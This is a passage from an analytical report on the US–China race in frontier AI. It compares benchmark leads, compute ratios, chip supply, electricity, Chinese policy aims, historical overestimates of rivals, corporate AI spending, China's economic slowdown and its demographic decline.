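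The size of this correction depends on why the lead matters. Customers can only buy released models, so release dates are the right ones to compare for market share. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant model is the one a company's own researchers are using.

Developers can also train for the tests and choose which results to publish. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks it chose. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none covered cyberattacks, biology or very long documents. American companies choose flattering benchmarks too, so this practice makes China look closer to the US than it is only if Chinese companies do it more.

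"Seven months behind" is also ambiguous. It can mean that American models reached the present Chinese level seven months ago, or it can be a forecast that China will take seven months to reach the present American level. Scaling01 estimated both gaps in July. It put K3 about five months behind on the first measure. For the second, it projected that the Chinese trend would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Using only the faster trends of Moonshot and Z.ai shortened that forecast to about nine months.

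80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks's remark that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China". Sacks has also said that every month counts. His figure is a reasonable description of the past, but it doesn't mean that China would catch up in six to nine months if American companies carried on as they are. Scaling01's trend lines for the two countries never cross on Epoch's index, but they cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index.

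### How much compute each country has

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 3.5:1 to about 16:1, mostly because they compare different things.

For whole countries, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States' share of the total at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of a little over 6 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at about 10 to 1 in November 2025, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) put it at about 9 to 1 in October 2026.

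The 16 to 1 figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, it compares the top laboratories in each country and includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies the figure to the two countries as a whole, which is probably a mistake. Parrack compares a leading American laboratory with a Chinese counterpart and gets only about 3.5 to 1.

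A made-up example shows how all three ratios could be true at once. Suppose America has 90 units of compute and China has 10, a ratio of 9 to 1. A leading American laboratory with 14 units then has about 16 times as much as a Chinese start-up with 0.9 units, but only 3.5 times as much as a Chinese technology giant with four. Real Chinese companies also differ greatly in size. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are much bigger than either start-up.

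The Institute for Progress estimates that an advantage of 16 to 1 should produce a lead of about 13 months. Each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio. On that assumption, a ratio of *R* should be worth

13 × log(*R*) / log(16) months.

| Ratio | What it compares | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | A leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 6 months |
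| 9 to 1 | The two countries (Parrack) | 10 months |
| 16 to 1 | Top laboratories in each country (Institute for Progress) | 13 months |

Only the last row is the institute's own estimate. The middle row would matter if each country put all its compute into one project, which neither has done. The measured lead is much shorter than 13 months, and according to the institute, Chinese companies recover about half of those 13 months through distillation.

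Beijing could narrow the gap by pooling the country's chips. In the example, a single Chinese project would have all ten units, compared with 14 for an American laboratory, so most of the American advantage would disappear unless American companies pooled their chips too. But China would have to take chips from every other Chinese developer and from services that people already use.

A shortage of compute also matters less for building one good model than for everything else. RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make large numbers of it or try out many new products. Parrack gives an example in which the United States has nine units of compute and China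 has one. If China uses half a unit for research, it has half a unit left to run its models. An American laboratory could match that research with half a unit, which would leave the United States with 8.5 units for running models, 17 times as much as China.

### Chips, electricity and researchers

China's compute depends on Nvidia chips it can still get and on Chinese chips, mostly designed by Huawei. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Huawei was aiming for 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, lacks the best chip-making machines because of export controls, and fewer than half of its chips worked, compared with about 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Developers also complained that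 Huawei's software was unstable and badly documented, so many used its chips to run models and saved their Nvidia chips for training.

Even so, the 2025 target was large compared with what a single model needs. Blablová and Rahman calculate that those chips could in theory perform 10^28 operations in a year, about 20 times Epoch's rough estimate for training xAI's Grok 4. In practice, dozens of companies share the chips, many of the chips are used to serve customers, and large clusters perform well below their theoretical maximum. China therefore has enough hardware to train a frontier model if it is willing to divert enough chips from other uses, but not enough to run as many experiments as American laboratories do.

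Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that Chinese chips were catching up. At the time, Nvidia's B200 could move data to and from memory 2.5 times as fast as Huawei's best chip. Tom's Hardware's figures for the next generation suggest that the gap has grown, with Nvidia's Rubin moving data about five times as fast as Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, considers 2027 and 2028 the most important years and expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be behind then.

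China's clearest advantage is electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times the 54 added in the United States, according to Straight Arrow News' *The US is winning the AI race*. American data-centre builders are struggling to find enough power, while China's power is plentiful and cheap enough to run less efficient chips. Huawei's 910C uses roughly twice as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's B200, according to Blablová and Rahman's figures.

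Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity can't replace missing chips, and adds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power. Her argument is convincing as long as chips are a tighter limit than electricity. It would be weaker if American companies had chips sitting unused for lack of power connections while Huawei's chip output grew quickly.

America may be keeping the AI researchers it has while attracting fewer new ones, in which case its advantage would shrink over years rather than within a seven-month lead. Qian cites a study in which 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. Straight Arrow News cites Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

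### What Beijing says it wants

The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. A country can lead in research, in industry or in the number of people using the technology, and later Chinese policy has concentrated on use. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" initiative, instructing ministries and provinces to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It set targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, which China could meet without ever having a better model than America's.

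The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan repeat the AI Plus programme and ask for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software, so Beijing does not intend to stay dependent on foreign hardware. According to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on AI in Shanghai stressed open-source models and cooperation with poorer countries.

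Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, adoption and putting AI into physical machines than about a single race to AGI. JPMorganChase similarly interprets the strategy as a bet that wide use will matter more than having the best model. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is following closely behind American models so that it can win in applications such as manufacturing and weapons.

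Chan thinks China's focus on AI adoption is partly a response to its shortage of compute and capital. If so, the strategy is weaker evidence of what Beijing ultimately wants, because the government might try to develop AI faster if it had more chips.

Chinese political and business leaders have also expressed interest in general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. American analysts often translate this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe any modern chatbot. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, was much clearer in September 2025, when he said AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was artificial superintelligence.

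Other Chinese executives want to stop following. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with Washington.

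The Chinese armed forces want AI too. China's 2019 defence white paper describes warfare as becoming "intelligentised", and in 2025 the army issued tenders for systems that used DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation found that researchers connected to the army and the defence industry were working on distillation, including ways to avoid detection. This shows that China would put better models to military use. It is little evidence of whether the state is trying to build superhuman AI, because any modern army would want these tools, and a secret project would be unlikely to seek suppliers through public tenders.

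Anthropic takes the more alarmed view that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI to repress people at home and strengthen its armed forces. That could be true under either account of Beijing's aims, because a government doesn't need superhuman AI to watch its citizens more closely.

Most likely, the Chinese state mainly wants AI to be widely used, while some companies pursue AGI with its approval. If Beijing were secretly rushing to build superhuman AI, it would probably be gathering chips into one or two projects and keeping the results private. Instead, dozens of developers compete for chips, Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models on the Chinese market, and the leading companies publish models that Americans can download. A small secret project might still exist, but a large one would need chips that these companies badly want.

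That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company could reach the frontier without a government plan and Beijing could then take control of the result. Aims can also change quickly in response to American progress. According to a source quoted in AI Under Heaven, DeepSeek's founders were considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and self-driving cars before ChatGPT's release convinced Liang Wenfeng to bet on language models. If Jeffrey Ding is right about the value of spreading a technology widely, China's aim of getting AI into wide use is itself a serious challenge to the United States.

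### Two rivals that Americans overestimated

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviets could have about 100 intercontinental missiles by around 1960 and 500 a few years later. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

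The Soviets could have built many more missiles than they did. But their first model was expensive and slow to prepare for launch, so they waited for a better one while Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass production. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

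The United States initially had reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that such a bomb might be possible. But in 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research programme that never produced a working reactor. Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project when he learned that Germany had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

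In both cases Americans knew roughly what a rival could do and assumed the rival was doing it. Qian accuses people in Washington of a similar mistake when they treat Chinese plans as achievements. But starting the bomb project was reasonable given what people knew in 1939, because even a small chance of Hitler getting the weapon first was worth great effort to prevent. Deciding whether to continue was harder in 1944, when the original reason for the project was gone and people had found others.

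Neither case shows that China is weaker than it looks. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it, whereas American analysts in 1957 could not inspect Soviet missile sites. The uncertainty about China is mainly about unreleased models, the number of chips and what the leadership might decide next. Satellites are less useful for this because a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are training. The rival turned out to be behind in both cases, but American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviets tested one that August.

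## China's economic limits

One reply to the race argument is that China's growth is slowing for lasting reasons, while frontier AI needs more capital every year. On this view, China will fall behind even if the United States does not speed up AI development, so the United States has time to be careful.

The first premise is largely true, and the second has been true so far. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a country as large as China can spend heavily on one industry even when its economy grows slowly. At the end of 2026, Chinese companies also seem to have more trouble getting chips than raising money.

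### Why growth is slowing

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects China's economy to grow by 4.5% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, after 5% in 2025. It expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both years, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). Chinese growth was 4.3% in the second quarter of 2026, the slowest since late 2022, according to IANS's *IMF cuts China's growth forecast to 4.5 pc amid weak demand* (2026).

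Expensive oil explains part of China's slowdown, and oil may get cheaper. But in April the IMF named four causes that will last longer: the housing slump, a shrinking workforce, falling returns on investment and slower productivity growth (quoted in The Star, *IMF cuts China 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.4%*, 2026). Returns fall because a country that already has motorways and blocks of flats gains less from building more.

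Buyers spent 18.2 trillion yuan on new property in 2021 and 9.7 trillion in 2024, according to official figures. Many Chinese families keep most of their savings in their homes, so they spend less when prices drop. Local governments used to raise much of their money by selling land to developers, and they lost that income while they had large debts. The finance ministry put their off-the-books debt at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, about 11% of national output, and outside estimates are several times higher. Beijing has since assigned 550 billion yuan (about $82 billion) of unused borrowing quota to help local governments and finish existing projects, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *صندوق النقد يخفض توقعات نمو الصين إلى 4.5 %* (2026).

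Weak spending has also held prices down. Consumer inflation was zero in 2025, and the IMF expects only 1% in 2026. When prices stagnate or fall, companies can sell more goods without taking in more money, while their debts stay the same.

China's economy is slowing but still growing almost twice as fast as America's. If the IMF's rates for 2027 lasted, China's output would gain on America's by about 1.7% a year after adjusting for inflation. The weakness is also uneven, and AI, the industry that matters to the race argument, is in the healthy part of the economy. The New Indian Express' *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026) contrasts the property crisis with booming exports, electric vehicles and AI.

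### How the slowdown reaches AI developers

Cautious shoppers hurt Alibaba most directly, because it runs China's largest online shopping business. Its shares fell about 40% in 2026 as investors worried about consumer demand and the cost of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Yet its revenue from AI and cloud computing rose 53% in the September quarter, and it raised capital spending by 60%.

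The slowdown has hardly affected ByteDance. Its revenue grew by about 30% in the first half of 2026, and more than 30% of that revenue came from abroad. Profit fell slightly to $20 billion, which The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* attributes to its investment in AI. Profit was about 17% of revenue, down from 26% in 2023, according to *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. ByteDance is not short of capital yet, though. The same article notes that it recently borrowed about $30 billion from banks, reportedly its largest loan ever.

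Earning money from customers is a more serious problem. Chinese users dislike paying for online services, and ByteDance was only preparing to charge for its Doubao chatbot when it already had more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026; the figure is in Singapore dollars). Wages are also lower in China than in the United States. Companies will pay more for software that replaces more expensive labor, so American developers can charge more for the same ability and spend the income on compute.

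Start-ups have less money to draw on. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai have dropped to about a tenth of their peaks, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, which makes it expensive for them to raise money by selling stock. The government could provide some funding. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to Congress, describes a new $138 billion national venture capital fund that has robotics among its main targets. Even if the fund put everything into AI in a single year, that would be less than a fifth of what the four largest American spenders plan for 2026. Local governments have helped to pay for laboratories that collect training data for robots, but heavily indebted governments can contribute less.

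Weak consumption leaves Chinese AI companies with fewer paying customers, but it also gives the state more money to direct towards them. Households save what they don't spend, Chinese banks can lend those savings, and the state owns the largest banks.

### American and Chinese spending

In the spring of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. Their plans have since risen to as much as $740 billion, according to the *Financial Times*, as relayed by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Adding SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, would bring the total to $828 billion.

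The table compares figures for the third quarter of 2026, with yuan converted at 6.7 to the dollar. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |
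| Tencent | $12.1 billion | −$10.3 billion |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | −$5.1 billion |

ByteDance is privately owned and does not publish its spending. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* gives a 2026 figure of just over $30 billion, while people familiar with the company told Bloomberg that it was discussing as much as $70 billion, though they called that preliminary. A quarter of either sum would bring the three Chinese companies' total to between $27 billion and $37 billion, against $207 billion for the four American companies, or roughly six to eight times as much. This is a rough guide to AI spending because the companies don't separate AI from everything else they build, as Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) warns.

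Chinese spending is rising fast from this low base. In May, 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026) reported that analysts expected Tencent to spend 90 to 100 billion yuan in 2026, but it spent about 134 billion in the second and third quarters alone. Tencent's negative cash flow is also less alarming than it looks, because the company had prepaid for a lot of computing. Without those payments, its cash flow would have been a positive 16.9 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026).

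City News Service notes that Tencent and Google each put roughly 40% of their quarterly revenue into this spending. By that measure, Tencent is trying as hard as Google, and it spends less because it has less revenue.

American companies face financial limits too. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that four of the five biggest American spenders spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter. It also reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value in one day at the end of October, partly because investors were worried about the cost of AI. JPMorgan expects AI investment worldwide to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027, but thinks quarterly spending could stop growing by early 2028. If frontier AI needs ever more capital, American investors may refuse to supply it before the cost forces China to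 drop out.

### What it would cost China to match America

China's output in 2025 was about 140 trillion yuan by official figures, or $21 trillion at the same exchange rate. If *S* is the American spending that China wants to match, *Y* is China's annual output and *k* is the price of AI equipment in China relative to America, the share of output required is

*k* × *S* / *Y*.

If prices are equal, *k* is 1. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so a *k* of 1.6 is also worth trying.

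| Annual spending to match | Share of output, equal prices | Share of output, prices 60% higher |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four American giants, on average ($185 billion) | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| All four in 2026 ($740 billion) | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| JPMorgan's forecast for the whole world in 2027 ($1.4 trillion) | 6.7% | 10.7% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because the 60% applies to compute, and buildings and labour are cheaper in China. The three big Chinese companies are now spending at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7% of national output.

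Spending 3.5% of output on a single technology would be enormous. NASA's entire budget peaked at about 0.7% of American output in 1966, during the race to the Moon. But China invests around 40% of its output every year, so matching the four American companies would take about 9% of what it already invests. The government could redirect that much through its banks and state-owned companies. It would have to take the money from railways, factories, housing or the armed forces, or borrow more.

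Beijing could also fund a single project with the budget of one American giant, rather than match all four. Much of the American spending pays for serving customers, and the four companies duplicate each other's work. One such project would cost about 1% of China's output, which the country could afford even in a bad year.

Slower growth changes these figures little. If American spending doubles to $1.48 trillion over five years, matching it will take 5.8% of Chinese output if China grows by 4% a year, or 6.4% if it grows by 2%. Halving the growth rate therefore adds 0.6 percentage points to the share of output required, while the doubling of American spending adds more than two. The slowdown becomes important only if it lasts much longer or turns into a financial crisis that leaves banks unable to lend.

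The difference in economic size explains little of the present gap in AI spending between America and China. America's economy is about one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, but its companies are spending six to eight times as much on AI.

The reply that America can relax because China will fall behind for lack of money holds only if the cost of frontier AI keeps rising. American spending is a large part of why it rises, so if American companies slowed down and spent less, China would need less money to keep up. The reply would still hold if they slowed their research but kept buying compute.

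### Whether chips are the tighter limit

Chinese companies began to plan for lower spending, rather than simply spending the same money elsewhere, after Washington restricted their use of rented chips abroad in November 2026. Mint's *China’s AI race* cites a Reuters report in which three unnamed sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. One of them expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026.

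Tencent is considering moving up to half its budget for Nvidia chips, at least 30 billion yuan, to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are redirecting part of theirs too, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). But Chinese chipmakers already struggle to meet demand. Moonshot AI has warned that losing rented chips could stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year.

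This is good, though not conclusive, evidence that chips are the tighter limit for now. Alibaba's investors would probably have welcomed lower spending anyway, and Chinese executives may prefer to blame Washington. China certainly has enough dollars. Its trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025, far more than the American giants' whole annual budget, but American law stops Chinese companies from spending it on the best chips.

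Over a longer period, money can buy chip factories. Chan compares China's drive for self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market before 2023. Huawei was aiming to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to make 500,000 chips. These chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. The AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s if America enforced its export controls poorly, and by the late 2030s if it enforced them well.

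China's finances therefore matter most in the 2030s, when a poorer government might have built fewer chip factories. Until then, the reply may be right that China will fall behind, but because American controls work, not because its economy is weak. In that case, a president who relaxed the controls would remove the obstacle, no matter how slowly China was growing.

### What a determined government can do

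The Soviet Union is the standard example of a country with a weak economy that kept up with a richer rival in an area it prioritised. American intelligence estimated that its output was around half of America's and that it spent about 15% of that output on defence in the 1980s, more than twice the American share. It tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and roughly matched the American nuclear arsenal by the 1970s.

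In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, the economists Guo and Xu (2026) see Soviet history as a warning to Beijing. They argue that China's borrowing to pay for AI and chips has worsened its debts, and that state-backed companies waste money when they expect the government to rescue them, as Soviet companies did. They may be right about where this leads, but the Soviet Union lasted 42 years after its first atomic bomb test. A similar delay would put China's bankruptcy in the 2060s, too late to ease concerns about competition in 2028.

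Slow growth may even push Beijing further towards AI. In July the IMF credited China's growth to public building projects, high-tech manufacturing and exports while consumption stayed weak, according to *IMF reports China's economy promising* (Robinson, 2026) in the state-run China Daily. A government that can't revive housing has good reason to support the industries that are still growing, and automation will look more attractive as the workforce shrinks. Guo and Xu doubt that this would work, because they argue that China's problem is that people buy too little, which automation doesn't fix. This is a reasonable criticism of AI as economic policy, but governments often persist with policies that economists dislike.

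Foreign pressure has had a similar effect before. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China's relationship with technology, describes how the 1991 Gulf War showed Chinese commanders that they were decades behind the Americans, and how Chinese leaders then ordered high-tech modernisation. According to the essay, this and later shocks, including Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, sped up projects such as China's own satellite navigation system. China's leaders funded this modernisation even though the country was much poorer in 1991 than it is now.

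### Political control and innovation

Guo and Xu's deeper argument is that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism, because inventions that build on one another require secure property rights, independent courts, investors who take risks and customers with money. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts, banks and universities and can give orders to private firms. They think such a system can produce a single spectacular success, such as DeepSeek or the Soviet Sputnik, but not the long run of inventions that changes a whole economy. They add that major international AI awards have rarely, if ever, gone to work done at Chinese institutions.

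The historical claim is too strong. Only a small minority of British men could vote when the industrial revolution began, and Germany led the world in chemicals while its chancellor answered to the emperor rather than parliament. Secure property and competition may matter more than elections. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a subtler argument, which The Ideas Letter applies to China, that lasting development requires a strong state and a society strong enough to restrain it. Chinese society can hardly restrain its strong state, yet the economy grew about a hundredfold in four decades. Supporters of the theory can answer that catching up is easier than inventing, and that the theory predicts the present slowdown.

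Chinese AI developers have made original advances as well as copying others. DeepSeek designed a method called sparse attention, which reduces the computing and memory a model needs, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed another way to handle very long documents efficiently. Chan told Congress that distillation could not fully explain such progress and that American researchers recognised the Chinese work as original. At one point in 2022, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at leading AI conferences. This does not prove that China could produce the next fundamental idea in AI, but it does show that party control has not stopped a steady series of useful ones, which may be all a close follower needs.

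Political control could do more damage if Beijing used it to solve the money and chip shortages. The Ideas Letter describes how Stone, China's first private computer company, founded in 1984, quickly overtook state-led efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance are private companies too, and they compete with one another. Pooling their chips in a single national project would end much of the competition that has made Chinese AI good.

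## China's shrinking population

China's workforce is aging and will soon be much smaller, and a housing market recovery will not stop either trend. This is the firmest evidence for the view that America has time to be careful with AI, because higher birth rates would take many years to add workers. But most of the effects will arrive after 2035, and frontier AI needs far fewer people than most industries do.

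### The figures

China's population fell by 3.39 million in 2025, to 1,404.89 million, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). There were 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths. In 2019 there were 14.7 million births, according to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), a Bank of Finland bulletin.

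The fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates. Without immigration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to stay the same size. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still its latest set of projections, puts China's rate at 1.02 for 2025 (reprinted in StatisticsTimes, *Demographics of China*, 2026). But the UN expected 8.71 million births that year, 10% more than China counted. Reducing the rate in proportion gives about 0.93. The demographer Nicholas Eberstadt calculates that if the 2025 pattern lasted, 100 women of childbearing age today would have 43 daughters and 18 granddaughters (*China's Coming Population Crash Scrambles the Global Balance of Power*, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026).

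Chinese population counts contain errors, partly because parents hid births from officials under the one-child policy, but the estimated errors are too small to change the trend. Eberstadt noted in an earlier paper, in the Hoover Institution's *Governance in an Emerging New World*, that the UN thought the 2010 census had missed about 30 million people. The National Bureau of Statistics of China estimates in its *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) that the survey missed 0.72% of the population, or about 10 million people.

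| | Now | About 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 1,405 million | 1,345 million | 1,260 million |
| People aged 15 to 64 | 990 million | 930 million | 740 million |
| People aged 65 and over per 100 aged 15 to 64 | 21 | 33 | about 50 |

These figures are approximate because they combine several sources. Rhodium Group, a research firm, projects that China will lose nearly 60 million people within a decade. The 2050 figures follow from UN projections cited by Eberstadt, in which the population falls by more than 150 million, the working-age group shrinks by a quarter and nearly a third of Chinese people are 65 or older. The last row is the old-age dependency ratio. In *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China*, International Monetary Fund economists Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg (2026) put it at 21.2 in 2024 and expect it to double by 2041. The figure of 33 assumes a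 steady rate of increase between those years.

### Workers who are already alive

Everyone who will be 15 to 64 in 2041 is already alive, so the size of China's future workforce can be estimated from the UN's current age groups. In 2026 about 990 million people in China are aged 15 to 64. The people who will be in that age range in 2036 are now 5 to 54, and there are 932 million of them. Those who will be in it in 2041 are now under 50, and there are 868 million of them. Deaths will lower both numbers somewhat, and immigration to China is too small to raise them. A baby boom starting in 2027 would not raise them either, because the children would still be under 15 in 2041.

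The 2050 figure is less certain, because people aged 15 to 24 in that year will have been born between 2026 and 2035.

The government can still change how many of these people work. Chinese retirement ages were among the lowest in the world until a reform began raising them in 2025. RAND's *China's Retirement Reform and the 2035 Statutory Working-Age Window* (2026) estimates that the change will keep 48 million more people below retirement age in 2035, enough to hold the legal working-age population roughly flat until then. They may not all have jobs, but if they do, China will lose few workers in the years that worry Americans most.

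The number of young adults in China will rise before it falls. China has about 160 million people in their twenties. Moving today's age groups forward gives 176 million in 2036, because the large classes born before the birth rate collapsed are still at school, followed by 164 million in 2041 and 119 million in 2046. Universities, employers and the army will therefore not feel the full effect of the fall in births until the 2040s.

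### How ageing could weaken China

Population decline most directly affects output. Bonthuis and his colleagues expect the number of people aged 20 to 60 to fall from 840 million to 614 million by 2050, or about 1.2% a year. If output per worker grew by 4% a year, the economy would grow by only about 2.8%. The loss from ageing is larger in their model, about two percentage points of annual growth between 2024 and 2050, because a shrinking workforce also reduces investment. Later retirement would recover only 0.2 points. They also cite a study that estimates the loss at 1.1 to 1.4 points over five decades.

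Two percentage points of annual growth make an enormous difference to an economy over 25 years, but over five years they would have little effect on what it costs China to match American spending on AI.

Bonthuis and colleagues project that China's pension spending will rise from 5.4% of output to 11.9% by 2050, or to 15.3% without the later retirement ages. The smaller increase, 6.5% of output, is nearly twice what China would have to spend to match all four American companies in 2026. The Hoover Institution warned in 2018 that spending on the elderly could leave China less money for its armed forces and for lending abroad.

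But the increase would be spread over 25 years, averaging only a quarter of a percentage point a year. Pensions also move money from workers to retired people, who spend much of it in China, whereas data centres use up steel, chips and engineers. And Beijing can keep pensions low, as it already does in the countryside. Doubling the basic pension that most rural people receive would cost only 0.6% of output in 2050.

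China is likely to have enough young people to fill its armed forces even if, as Eberstadt expects, the number aged 18 to 23 falls by more than half by 2050. It has about 79 million people in their early twenties, and its armed forces have about two million members. RAND's *Can China Stop Its Demographic Slide* (2026) concludes that a more technological army will need fewer but better recruits, who may have more attractive offers elsewhere. Eberstadt also wonders how many casualties a country of only children would accept. If Chinese leaders come to fear casualties more, they will have another reason to want drones and other uncrewed weapons.

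Ageing can also reduce saving, because people save while they work and spend their savings after they retire. China is far from short of savings, and because consumption is so weak, a moderate fall in saving would help the economy.

Some researchers think ageing has begun to affect Chinese foreign policy. In *Population, Power, and Security*, Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues point out that Beijing has replaced some of its big construction projects abroad with smaller ones that are more likely to be profitable, and they link this to ageing and slower growth. But bad loans would have led any lender to do the same, so the change is weak evidence about population. Montoya and colleagues also warn that Beijing might move against Taiwan before its problems get worse, in which case decline would make China more dangerous for a time.

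### Growth, welfare or births

Emma Zang's analysis for the Asia Society, *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change*, describes three things Beijing wants to do: raise productivity through AI and automation, pay for better pensions and care, and persuade people to have more children. Zang thinks it can pursue any two of these together but can't achieve all three.

One reason is that local governments have little money to spare. The goals also conflict. Automation removes some of the junior jobs graduates would otherwise take, and young people without secure work put off having children. Women who look after elderly parents have less time for babies or paid work, and the burden on these women grows if the retirement age rises without more public childcare and elder care.

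This is a conflict over budgets and time, so it is less strict than a logical trilemma. Zang accepts that AI could ease it by making China richer. Her forecasts have also been somewhat pessimistic. She expected growth of 3.5% to 4% in 2026, below the IMF's forecast of 4.5%.

The effect on the race with America depends on which goal Beijing gives up. In the future that Zang considers most likely, it makes modest progress on productivity and welfare but fails to raise the birth rate. RAND found that a decade of policies to encourage births had already failed. This failure would do almost no harm to China's AI development before the 2040s, since any extra children born now would be too young to help until then, and it could even leave more money for machines.

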